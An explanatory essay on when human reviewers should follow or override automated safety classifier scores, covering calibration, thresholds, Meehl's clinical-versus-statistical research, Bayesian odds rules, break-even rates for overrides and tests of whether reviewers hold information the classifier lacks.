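# Human review of automated safety classifier decisions: when to follow the score and when to override it

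## What a reviewer receives from a classifier and what the reviewer may do with it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each case a score. Organisations use classifiers to identify posts, accounts, families and defendants that may cause or suffer harm. In many settings, a human reviewer then looks at the case and either accepts the program's recommendation or overrides it. Psychologists have debated since the 1940s how far a reviewer should trust a formula, and lawmakers have recently taken up the question. Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents providing for human checks on public-sector algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty of them restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human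 input without defining the term precisely.

Many different fields use review steps of this kind. Social media companies score posts for threats, hate speech or gore, and moderators rule on some of the high-scoring posts. AI companies score conversations and accounts for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, and staff decide whether to warn or ban the user. On the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff consult the estimate when choosing which reports to investigate. Judges in many American bail courts see a score such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates risks such as a defendant's failure to appear in court. In hospitals, software flags patients whose condition may soon worsen, and a doctor or nurse decides whether to act.

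### One post, from score to appeal

Suppose a user writes "I'll burn your house down tonight" in reply to another user. The classifier processes the inputs its designers chose, such as the text, the age of the account and its earlier violations. It then computes a classifier score, a number that expresses how likely the post is to be harmful. This post gets 0.86. The company has set a threshold of 0.80, the score above which the system recommends action, so the system recommends removing the post. A reviewer then sees the post, along with material the classifier may never have processed, such as the rest of the thread. The reviewer reads the thread, sees that the two users are playing Minecraft, and must either remove the post or leave it up. That decision is final unless someone appeals and a second person reviews the post.

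How much a reviewer can infer from a score of 0.86 depends on whether the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. In the criminal court example from *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), close to 10% of released convicts to whom a model gives a 10% probability of reoffending should reoffend. If the moderation score is calibrated, about 14 of every 100 posts that score 0.86 are harmless. To rescue these, the reviewer has to find them without letting through many of the other 86. Without calibration, the reviewer cannot tell from the score how many posts are harmless. Very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration.

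Such studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, a commercial risk score. These tools rank defendants better than chance but far from perfectly, so a well-informed person has, in principle, many mistakes to correct.

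A false positive is a harmless case that the system marks for action, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets pass. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. Data cannot settle where the threshold should lie. Whether a 35% risk of reoffending counts as high, and whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than other crimes, are normative questions according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A platform faces the same kind of question when it weighs removing a joke against missing a real threat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn against judging a system by its overall accuracy. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Harmful posts are even rarer on most platforms, so overall accuracy is more misleading there.

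An override is a final decision that differs from the one the score recommends. Leaving the Minecraft post up would be a downward override, because the outcome is more lenient than the recommendation. Removing a post that scored 0.40 would be an upward override. A downward override corrects a false positive if the reviewer is right and creates a false negative if the reviewer is mistaken. An upward override can catch a false negative, but a mistaken one punishes somebody who did nothing wrong.

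A person may predict better or worse than the score for several reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts X, and the human prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is private information, meaning facts about the case that the person can see and the tool cannot, such as the Minecraft thread. The term ε is noise, which includes fatigue, a defendant's demeanour, the reviewer's temper after three hours of reading threats, and anything else that draws attention but predicts little or nothing. The functions f and g also differ, since the tool and the person can weigh the same facts differently. A reviewer who departs from the score may be acting on any of these, and may not know which.

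The opposite failure is automation bias, which means accepting an automated output without checking it enough to notice its errors. Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. A reviewer with this bias adds salary costs and delay to the process but corrects very few errors.

An organisation also cannot count on appeals to correct wrong decisions. Green points out that a right to human review after the fact leaves it to the injured person to ask, once the harm has happened, and that many people lack the means or knowledge to do so. In moderation, appeals also mostly concern removed posts, because someone whose threat wrongly stayed up has no reason to complain.

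### Degrees of latitude

An organisation can give its reviewers anything from no say to a wholly independent judgment. Running from least latitude to most, the main arrangements are these:

1. No override. The score and the threshold settle the case, and people only maintain the system or hear appeals.
2. Override with a second person's approval. The reviewer may disagree with the score, but the disagreement takes effect only if a supervisor or colleague agrees.
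3. The stated-reason rule. The score's decision stands unless the reviewer records a specific reason for departing from it. "This seems fine to me" would not do; "the thread is a Minecraft game" might.
4. Free override. The reviewer sees the score and may decide otherwise without giving a reason.
5. A decision before the score appears. The reviewer commits to a judgment first, so that the score cannot colour it, and the organisation needs some further rule for cases where the two disagree.

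The order is rough. A supervisor who signs everything leaves a reviewer more room than a short list of admissible reasons does.

European law restricts the first arrangement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people, with several exceptions, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Developers of court risk scores tend to promise free override. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, stresses that judges need not follow it, and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the computed risk where appropriate. Green objects that such documents present discretion as a safeguard without evidence that the people who hold it use it well. He adds that any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the letter of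 a ban on "solely" automated decisions. If a reviewer is free to override the score but approves everything, the decisions are the same as they would be with no override.

### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the dispute its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Meehl limited his question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data, and asked whether a statistical rule or a professional's informal judgment predicted the outcome more accurately. He used "clinical" for the informal judgment of any specialist, including doctors, counsellors and parole board members.

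In the oldest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors (type of offence, age, earlier offences and so on) were favourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this simple count at predicting which men would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting which would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, which the count could not do.

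Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study is closer to the situation of a present-day reviewer, because the people in it had more information than the formula. College counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students using each student's aptitude score, high school record, an interview, a personality inventory, further test scores and an eight-page form about the student's life. The equation used only the aptitude score and high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades significantly better. Apparently, either the extra information wasn't useful for predicting grades or the counsellors didn't use it well.

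In 1954 Meehl had about 20 studies comparing statistical methods with professional judgment, and by Grove and Meehl's later count the statistical method did at least as well in every one. William Grove and four colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one side as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard the formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two were nearly tied in 64. The professionals had at least as much information as the formula in every study, and more in most. Their experience and length of training made little difference, and the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common. A separate meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006 found much the same. According to Recht,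 it covered 48 predictions, of which statistical methods did better on 52%, clinical judgment did better on 10%, and the two were comparable on 38%.

Recht thinks this should surprise nobody. Take all the cases that share the same recorded facts, and let q be the fraction that turn out positive. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these cases a probability p, and the penalty is the squared distance between p and the outcome (1 or 0). The average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. So the group's rate is the best possible forecast for anyone who has only those facts. Recht calls the game rigged because a rule that has learned the rates is bound to do well when forecasts are scored by averages.

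The derivation also shows when a reviewer could still do better than the formula. The reviewer may know a fact that isn't in the recorded data, or the formula's estimate of q may be wrong. Recht gives reasons to expect such errors, since data may be sparse or missing and formulas lose accuracy as the population changes. Moderation classifiers should be especially prone to losing accuracy this way, because people who post banned material have a strong incentive to change how they write.

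Recht's deeper objection is that average accuracy leaves out benefits that doctors and judges often consider, and that the person affected by a decision cares about one case. Grove and Meehl answered the point about single cases with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. He would still care about the odds, even though he plays only once. That seems right about prediction, but it doesn't address the judge who releases a defendant for reasons other than risk. If a record of overrides doesn't separate such cases from disagreements about risk, it will make the judge look like a bad forecaster.

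The general lesson about consistency probably carries over to content moderation and misuse review. But researchers in the old studies could check judgments against an outcome, such as a student's grades or whether a parolee reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk assessment as their focal case for this reason, and contrast it with the legal correctness of an opinion, which is intrinsically hard to measure. Deciding whether a post breaks a rule against glorifying violence is more like assessing a legal opinion, because the decision can usually be checked only against another person's reading of the post. Similarly, an AI company that bans an account may never learn what the account's owner intended.

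### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override the formula. In his best-known example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on a Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would then abandon that estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but this one matters more than everything the equation includes. Grove and Meehl also concede that, although each such fact is rare, there may be so many kinds that together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

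Meehl feared that reviewers would take this as broad permission to override the score and would see broken legs everywhere. He and Grove argued against doing so with simple arithmetic. If a professional agrees with the formula in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and departs from it in the other 100, the two are equally accurate on the 900, so any difference between them comes from the 100. A professional who is right in 60 of those finishes 20 cases ahead of the formula, and one who is right in 40 finishes 20 behind. (The break-even rate covers cases where one kind of error does more harm than the other.) Since professionals almost never finish ahead, Grove and Meehl conclude that professionals' departures tend to be wrong. For the 64 studies that ended in a near tie, it fits better to conclude that good and bad departures roughly cancelled out.

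People keep overriding formulas even when this does not improve results. Grove and Meehl blame selective memory, and quote the economist Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss." A professional remembers the case in which he would have corrected the formula's error and forgets the errors that the same habit caused elsewhere. Moderation may strengthen this tendency, because a reviewer sees at once the benefit of saving a harmless joke from removal but may never learn what followed from leaving up a genuine threat.

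Unlike most supposed broken legs, the hip cast is also easy to verify by looking, and everyone agrees on how it affects a person's plans for the evening. The game in the Minecraft thread is easy to verify too, since it is there on the screen, but its significance is less clear, because people who quarrel over a game do sometimes mean what they write. A user who asks an AI model for code to break into a network may say that the network's owner has hired him to test it. If true, that might justify overriding the score, but the reviewer usually cannot check it, and a criminal would write the same sentence.

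Grove and Meehl saw a gap in their own argument. Professionals sometimes disagree with a formula because they have spotted a special fact, but often, perhaps mostly, they disagree because they have weighted the formula's own facts poorly or inconsistently from one case to the next. There could be a few sound broken-leg departures among many of these weighting errors. If so, forbidding departures that rest on a special fact would make matters worse, because it would remove the good departures and leave the errors. If research confirmed this, Grove and Meehl would teach professionals that the formula generally does better than they do, and that they should require strong grounds for going against it. In 1996 they knew of no study of this question. Thirty years later, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe the evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions as limited.

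## Working out when an override does more good than harm

Grove and Meehl counted a professional's departures from the formula after the outcomes were known, and they weighted every error equally. A reviewer has to decide before the outcome is known, and some errors do more harm than others. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for a single post, and adding up the harm from errors gives a rule for a batch of overrides.

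### The odds rule for a single case

The rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds that a post is harmful are the probability that it is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The reviewer then sees something new, such as the rest of the thread. By Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds from the score × (probability of the evidence if the post is harmful ÷ probability of the evidence if it is harmless)

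The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the threshold is 0.5, the reviewer should clear the post once the odds that it is harmful fall below 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 means the odds start at 9 to 1, so clearing the post takes evidence at least nine times as likely if the post is harmless as if it is harmful. With a score of 0.6, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, so evidence 1.5 times as likely is enough. A reviewer who has seen nothing new should follow the score. This rule differs from advice averaging, in which the reviewer combines their own estimate with the score using the same weights in every case.

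The evidence a reviewer needs to override a score depends on how far the score is from the threshold. In the Minecraft example, the threshold of 0.80 corresponds to odds of harm of 4 to 1, and the post's score of 0.86 to odds of about 6.1 to 1. To leave the post up, the reviewer needs evidence only about 1.5 times (6.1 divided by 4) as likely if the post is harmless as if it is harmful. The thread very probably meets that standard, even allowing for players who mean what they write. Removing a post that scored 0.40 is much harder to justify under the same threshold, because its odds are 2 to 3, and raising them to 4 to 1 takes evidence six times as likely if the post is harmful as if it is harmless.

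When evidence fits an innocent explanation, reviewers can easily forget to ask how often guilty people would produce the same evidence. Suppose a user wants code for breaking into a network and says that its owner hired him. If 60% of real testers mention their contract and 30% of criminals invent one, an honest user is twice as likely as a criminal to make this claim. With a threshold of 0.5, that is enough to clear a request scored 0.6 but not one scored 0.7. Once criminals learn that the claim works, more of them will make it, and the ratio will fall towards 1. Confirmation from the network's owner would be far stronger evidence, because few criminals could obtain it.

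### What the rule assumes

The odds rule treats the score as a probability, so the score must be calibrated. Many classifiers rank cases roughly correctly but give inaccurate probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to do this, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If only 70% of the posts that score 0.9 are harmful, the true odds of harm are 7 to 3, not 9 to 1. A reviewer who still demands evidence nine times as likely to come from a harmless post as from a harmful one will leave many harmless posts down.

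A change in how common harmful posts are can distort the score even more. Developers often add extra harmful examples to the training set because harmful posts are rare. Elkan derives a correction that, in odds form, multiplies the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If half the training posts were harmful but only 1% of posts on the platform are, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so about 8% of posts with that score are harmful. The correction holds only if harmful posts on the platform resemble the harmful posts in the training set, and harmless posts resemble the harmless ones.

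The evidence must also be something the classifier has not already used. Suppose a clean record is three times as common among people who write harmless posts as among people who write harmful ones. Based on its text alone, a post has odds of 27 to 1 of being harmful. The classifier also uses the author's clean record, which lowers the odds to 9 to 1, a score of 0.9. A reviewer who notices the record and applies it again lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or 0.75. If the threshold is 0.80, the reviewer clears the post only because the record was counted twice.

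*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. In its medical example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the system draw on separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%. But if they always agree because both read the same X-ray in the same way, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag. In the paper's theoretical model, a person who ignores a large overlap between their own evidence and the system's makes worse decisions with the system's advice than without it.

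Reviewers need to know what the classifier's inputs are to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the inputs include the Minecraft thread, the score of 0.86 already reflects the game context, at least roughly, and the reviewer has much less reason to clear the post.

### The break-even rate for a batch of overrides

Nobody can measure a likelihood ratio for every thread, but an organisation can check a batch of overrides and count how many were right. Let c_FP be the cost of acting against a harmless case and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Clearing a flagged case saves c_FP if the reviewer is right and costs c_FN if the reviewer is wrong. If a share r of these downward overrides is right, they do more good than harm when

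r × c_FP > (1 − r) × c_FN, which means r > c_FN/(c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. It is 50% when the two costs are equal, the standard that Grove and Meehl used, and 75% when the cost of a miss is three times that of a wrongful action. Upward overrides reverse the costs, since a correct one avoids c_FN and a mistaken one incurs c_FP. Their break-even rate is c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), or 25% in the same example.

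Elkan shows that the same formula, c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), gives the best threshold for a calibrated score. The threshold is therefore the break-even rate for upward overrides, and one minus the threshold is the break-even rate for downward overrides. It can make sense to act on a case that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through the opposite case, in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

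A company with a threshold of 0.80 therefore acts as if removing a harmless post were four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up. If the company does hold that view, its reviewers need to be right in only 20% of their downward overrides, but in 80% of their upward ones. But it may have chosen 0.80 for another reason, such as the number of posts its staff can read in a day. In that case, nobody can infer from the threshold how bad each mistake is, and somebody has to estimate that separately.

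Estimates of whether overrides do more good than harm are especially uncertain in misuse review at AI companies. If missing an attempt to build a weapon were 99 times as bad as wrongly banning a user, 99% of downward overrides would have to be right to break even. Few teams will make enough overrides to tell an accuracy of 99% from one of 97%.

### One thousand posts

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 posts and gets 850 right. One group of reviewers overrides 200 of its decisions and is right on 40% of them. They correct 80 errors and introduce 120, which leaves 810 posts right. A second group overrides only 50 and is right on 70%. They correct 35 errors and introduce 15, which leaves 870 right.

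The first group has some ability to spot errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens when a person cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. With this classifier's 15% error rate, 200 blind overrides would be right only 15% of the time, leaving about 710 posts classified correctly. The first group does much better than that but still does harm. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that beyond a certain number of overrides, no amount of skill can make them improve accuracy. The limit here is 300, because the classifier made only 150 errors and anyone who overrides more than 300 decisions must be wrong on more than half of them.

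These results can reverse when one type of error does more harm than the other. The table shows the net benefit in units of the less harmful error, assuming that all of a group's overrides go in one direction.

| Overrides | Equal costs | A miss costs 3 times as much | A wrongful removal costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 downward, 40% right | −40 | −280 | +200 |
| 50 downward, 70% right | +20 | −10 | +125 |
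| 200 upward, 40% right | −40 | +120 | −400 |
| 50 upward, 70% right | +20 | +90 | −25 |

The more careful group does net harm in two of the cells, even though it raises the number of correct decisions. An organisation that reports one success rate for all overrides could easily miss this, so it should count upward and downward overrides separately.

A batch that beats the break-even rate may still contain overrides that reviewers should not have made. Suppose reviewers based 30 of the second group's 50 overrides on a definite fact and were right in 27 of them. They based the other 20 on a hunch and were right in 8. That makes 35 of 50 correct, or 70%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, following the score in the 20 hunch cases would have been better, with 874 posts classified correctly instead of 870.

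*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such losses into two kinds. Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the AI. It is the gap between a person and an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and follows the AI's recommendation equally often, but in the best cases. Reliance loss is what that ideal decision-maker could still gain by following the AI more or less often. If none of the other posts was a better candidate for an override, the four posts lost to hunches are all reliance loss, and the remedy is fewer overrides.

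These calculations depend on knowing which overrides were right. A platform seldom has an outcome to check against, so it usually has to rely on an audit sample, in which people who see neither the score nor the first decision judge randomly drawn cases again. These auditors also make mistakes, so a measured success rate of 52% is weak evidence that more than half of a team's overrides were right.

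### Disagreeing with the ranking or with the threshold

In the table, 200 upward overrides bring a net benefit of 120 when a miss does three times as much harm as a wrongful removal, even though most of the overrides are wrong. Reviewers could achieve this without any special knowledge. Suppose the threshold was 0.5 and all 200 posts scored 0.40. If the score is calibrated, 80 of them are harmful, so a reviewer could get the same net benefit by removing all 200 unread. The benefit arises because the threshold was too high. Given the relative harms, it should have been 0.25.

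Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, build this distinction into their model of bail judges. Each judge ranks defendants by perceived risk and releases everyone below a personal cut-off. A judge may override the algorithm because she ranks the defendants differently, and her predictions may then be better or worse than the algorithm's. Or she may accept its ranking but want to release more or fewer people. To isolate the judges' predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

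You can't tell from a single log entry whether a reviewer disagreed with the score or with the threshold. Two reviewers may both leave up a post that scored 0.82, one because the thread shows it is a joke and the other because she thinks the company removes too much. Over many cases, the reviewer who wants a higher threshold will clear posts just above the current one whatever the thread contains, while the one who reads for context will sometimes clear a post that scored 0.95 and remove one that scored 0.82.

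If the company does remove too much, it should raise the threshold once. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this is straightforward with a calibrated score, because the new threshold follows from how the company now weighs wrongful removals against missed violations. If individual reviewers make the correction instead, whether a post stays up depends on who reads it, and whoever is on shift decides a question of values.

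Sometimes an error does more harm in one case than in another. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the threshold for refusing a payment should fall as the amount rises. Similarly, a moderator may agree that a threat has a 60% chance of being serious and still want it removed because it gives the victim's address. If such cases recur, the organisation can give them their own lower threshold so that reviewers no longer have to make the exception themselves.

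When capacity is limited, a reviewer who moves one case up the list pushes another down. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test of this on a graduate admissions committee in Oregon. Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above a cut-off based on grades and test scores. He then slipped in applicants from below it who seemed to have some strength not reflected in their grades and scores. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The same could happen on a child protection hotline with a fixed number of investigators, or in a misuse team that can examine 50 accounts a day. Post removal is less constrained, because a platform can leave one harmless post up without taking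 another down.

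## Testing whether reviewers know something the classifier does not

When a score is calibrated and the threshold reflects the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, a reviewer can do better only by noticing something the classifier missed. Most reviewers probably believe they do. An organisation can test that belief if it has recorded past decisions and can find out which were right.

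### What reviewers may know

Context outside the classifier's input, such as the Minecraft thread, is the simplest kind of private information. A hospital risk score typically uses entries in the patient's record, while the doctor can also look at the patient.

Reviewers may also know facts that are newer than the classifier's training data. For example, a moderator who has read the morning's news may know that a harmless-looking place name now refers to a massacre. The broken leg in Meehl's example was a fact of this kind. Reviewers may also notice that a score is wrong, as hotline workers in Allegheny County did when a software fault distorted some scores.

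Reviewers can learn other facts by asking. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The standard risk score for bleeding in the gut leaves them out, and the records of a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may not mention them, but an emergency-room doctor can ask. Moderators can seldom question the author of a post, but staff at an AI company could ask a user who claims to test networks for a living to have the network's owner confirm this.

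Knowing a policy's purpose is different from knowing a fact about the case. Suppose a platform bans graphic violence to stop people celebrating it, and someone posts footage of a killing as evidence of a war crime. A classifier trained on past removals may well give the footage a high score. A reviewer who knows why the rule exists may leave the footage up, but no later event will show whether she was right, since that depends on what the company wants the rule to do. If such posts are common, the company should write the exception into the policy and relabel its training data.

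Reviewers can be swayed by things that seem informative but are not, such as a defendant's demeanour or a vivid recent case. A moderator who leaves up a threat and learns that its author carried it out may then remove every similar post, although one case barely changes the odds that the next threat is serious. Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected defeats of the state university's football team. The judges presumably would not have given football as a reason. The organisation therefore has to check reviewers' decisions against what happens, not just ask them what they know.

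### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

Comparing reviewers' accuracy with the classifier's can mislead, because a reviewer can be less accurate and still know something the classifier does not. Alur and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, a private quantity U and chance. The algorithm makes the best possible prediction from X alone. One expert sees both quantities but registers only whether each is above or below zero, and adds some random error. He loses so much of the information in X that he can be much less accurate than the algorithm, yet his prediction still reflects U, which no algorithm trained only on X could do. A second expert, who registers only whether X is above or below zero, may also be less accurate than the algorithm, but her prediction contains no information beyond X.

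Both experts can be less accurate than the algorithm, so comparing accuracy doesn't tell them apart. That requires checking whether, among cases with the same X, the expert's predictions are still related to the outcomes. Statistically, this tests the hypothesis that the prediction and the outcome are independent given X. If the data contradict that hypothesis, the expert is using information that X leaves out.

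### The matched-pair test

The test that Alur and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the classifier's inputs, the reviewer's decision and the outcome.
2. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
3. Count the reviewer's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the reviewer's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision meant for its twin. Count the errors again.
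5. Repeat step 4 many times, and record how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the reviewer knows nothing beyond the inputs, chance determines which of two look-alike cases gets which decision. Shuffled decisions should then do as well as the real ones about half the time. If they almost never do, chance is a poor explanation for the real decisions' better performance.

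Suppose there are ten pairs of posts, each with one harmful post and one harmless post that look the same to the classifier. In every pair the reviewer calls one post harmful and the other harmless, and she gets nine pairs the right way round. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely results. One of them puts all ten pairs in the right order and ten put exactly nine in the right order, so guessing would do at least this well in 11 cases out of 1,024, or about 1.1% of the time. (Alur and colleagues settle ties by another coin toss. Counting every tie against the reviewer, as here, is slightly stricter.)

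Many pairs don't affect the result, because a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged if the reviewer made the same decision about both posts or if both turned out the same way. In each remaining pair, a swap either adds one false positive and one false negative or removes one of each, so the result is the same whether a miss is as bad as a wrongful removal or fifty times worse. General leniency doesn't help a reviewer either, because someone who merely wants a higher threshold will tend to clear both posts in a pair, and that pair then doesn't count.

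The test needs close matches. If two paired cases differ in the classifier's inputs, the reviewer may be responding to those differences, and the test may wrongly suggest that she has private information. This is a serious problem for text because hardly any two posts are alike. Alur and colleagues also allow cases to be matched on the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs, so a platform could pair posts that both scored 0.86. A positive result would then show only that reviewers add information to this particular score, and a better classifier with the same inputs might make them unnecessary. But an organisation deciding whether to permit overrides of its current classifier still needs to know whether reviewers add information to the score it has now.

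### Emergency-room patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score combines nine items, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return with bleeding in that time.

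By the usual measures, the doctors did no better than a simple cut-off on the score:

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

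The matched-pair test compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items. In 44 pairs, the patients differed in both the doctor's decision and the outcome, and the doctors ordered 42 of those pairs correctly. Shuffling the decisions produced a result that good less than once in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers matched patients on the score alone, the doctors ordered 36 pairs correctly and 3 incorrectly. So the doctors knew something that the nine items don't capture, even though a hospital that followed the score would have made more correct decisions.

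Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. With 100 pairs, the same doctors had five in the right order and one in the wrong order, just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.061). A moderation team that accepts most of the classifier's recommendations will have the same difficulty, and a negative result from a small sample is very weak evidence about what its reviewers know.

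The study's outcome measure has a weakness, because only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure during that hospital stay. If some of these procedures were unnecessary, the doctors who admitted those patients would look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency-room doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that they could see when discharged patients came back. They could not see patients who went to a hospital outside the system. Their method assumes that the decision to admit doesn't affect the outcome, which is at best approximately true here.

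The difficulty is greater in moderation, because a platform that removes a threat will rarely learn whether the author meant it. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are seen only for some decisions. A platform can have auditors judge a sample of decisions instead, but the auditors must see the same context as the reviewers. Otherwise they will mark a reviewer wrong for recognising that a threat is about a Minecraft game. Auditors may also share the reviewers' prejudices. If both groups read swearing as a sign of violent intent, the test will come out positive even though neither knows anything about who is dangerous.

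The test also gives one result for a whole group. It does not identify which doctors had useful knowledge or what they knew, and blood thinners are only a plausible guess. A few good reviewers could produce a positive result for a large team. Angelova and colleagues found signs that bail judges differ in this way, with the best judges making more use of relevant private information.

### Using human judgment only where it helps

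Exact matching can't show an organisation in which cases its reviewers add something. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same bleeding patients by the nine items and got 669 groups, most of them containing only a handful of people. Anyone who tests hundreds of tiny groups one by one will find many that look significant by chance.

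Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, form larger groups by loosening what counts as a match. They first choose a class of algorithms that someone might realistically use, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable if no algorithm in that class can usefully separate its positive cases from its negative ones. Formally, the covariance between each algorithm's predictions and the outcomes within the group, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, must lie between −α and α, where α is a small number. The cases in a group can look quite different to a person, because they only have to be equivalent for predicting this outcome with these algorithms.

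The method divides the cases into such groups. Within each group, it learns from past data how outcomes vary with the human's judgment. Suppose half the posts in one group are harmful and no algorithm in the class can tell which. The best any of these algorithms can do is give each post a 50% probability of being harmful, which yields an average squared error of 0.25. A reviewer reads the posts and correctly identifies 70% of the harmful ones and 70% of the harmless ones. The method converts her verdict of "harmful" into a probability of 70% and her verdict of "harmless" into 30%, which reduces the average squared error to 0.21.

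The general theorem guarantees an improvement of at least four times the squared covariance between the human's judgments and the outcomes, minus an allowance of 2α for imperfect groups. In the example, the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which is exactly what the reviewer achieves. The method uses her judgments only where her past judgments were informative. If she were right only half the time, the covariance would be zero, and the method would give every post 50% regardless of her judgment.

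Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested this with 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct diagnosis and compared three other radiologists with the algorithms. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and algorithms were about equally accurate overall. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse in 148 patients. Among those patients who didn't have a collapsed lung, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% respectively. Across the 148 patients, each radiologist's diagnoses correlated better with the correct ones than any algorithm's did.

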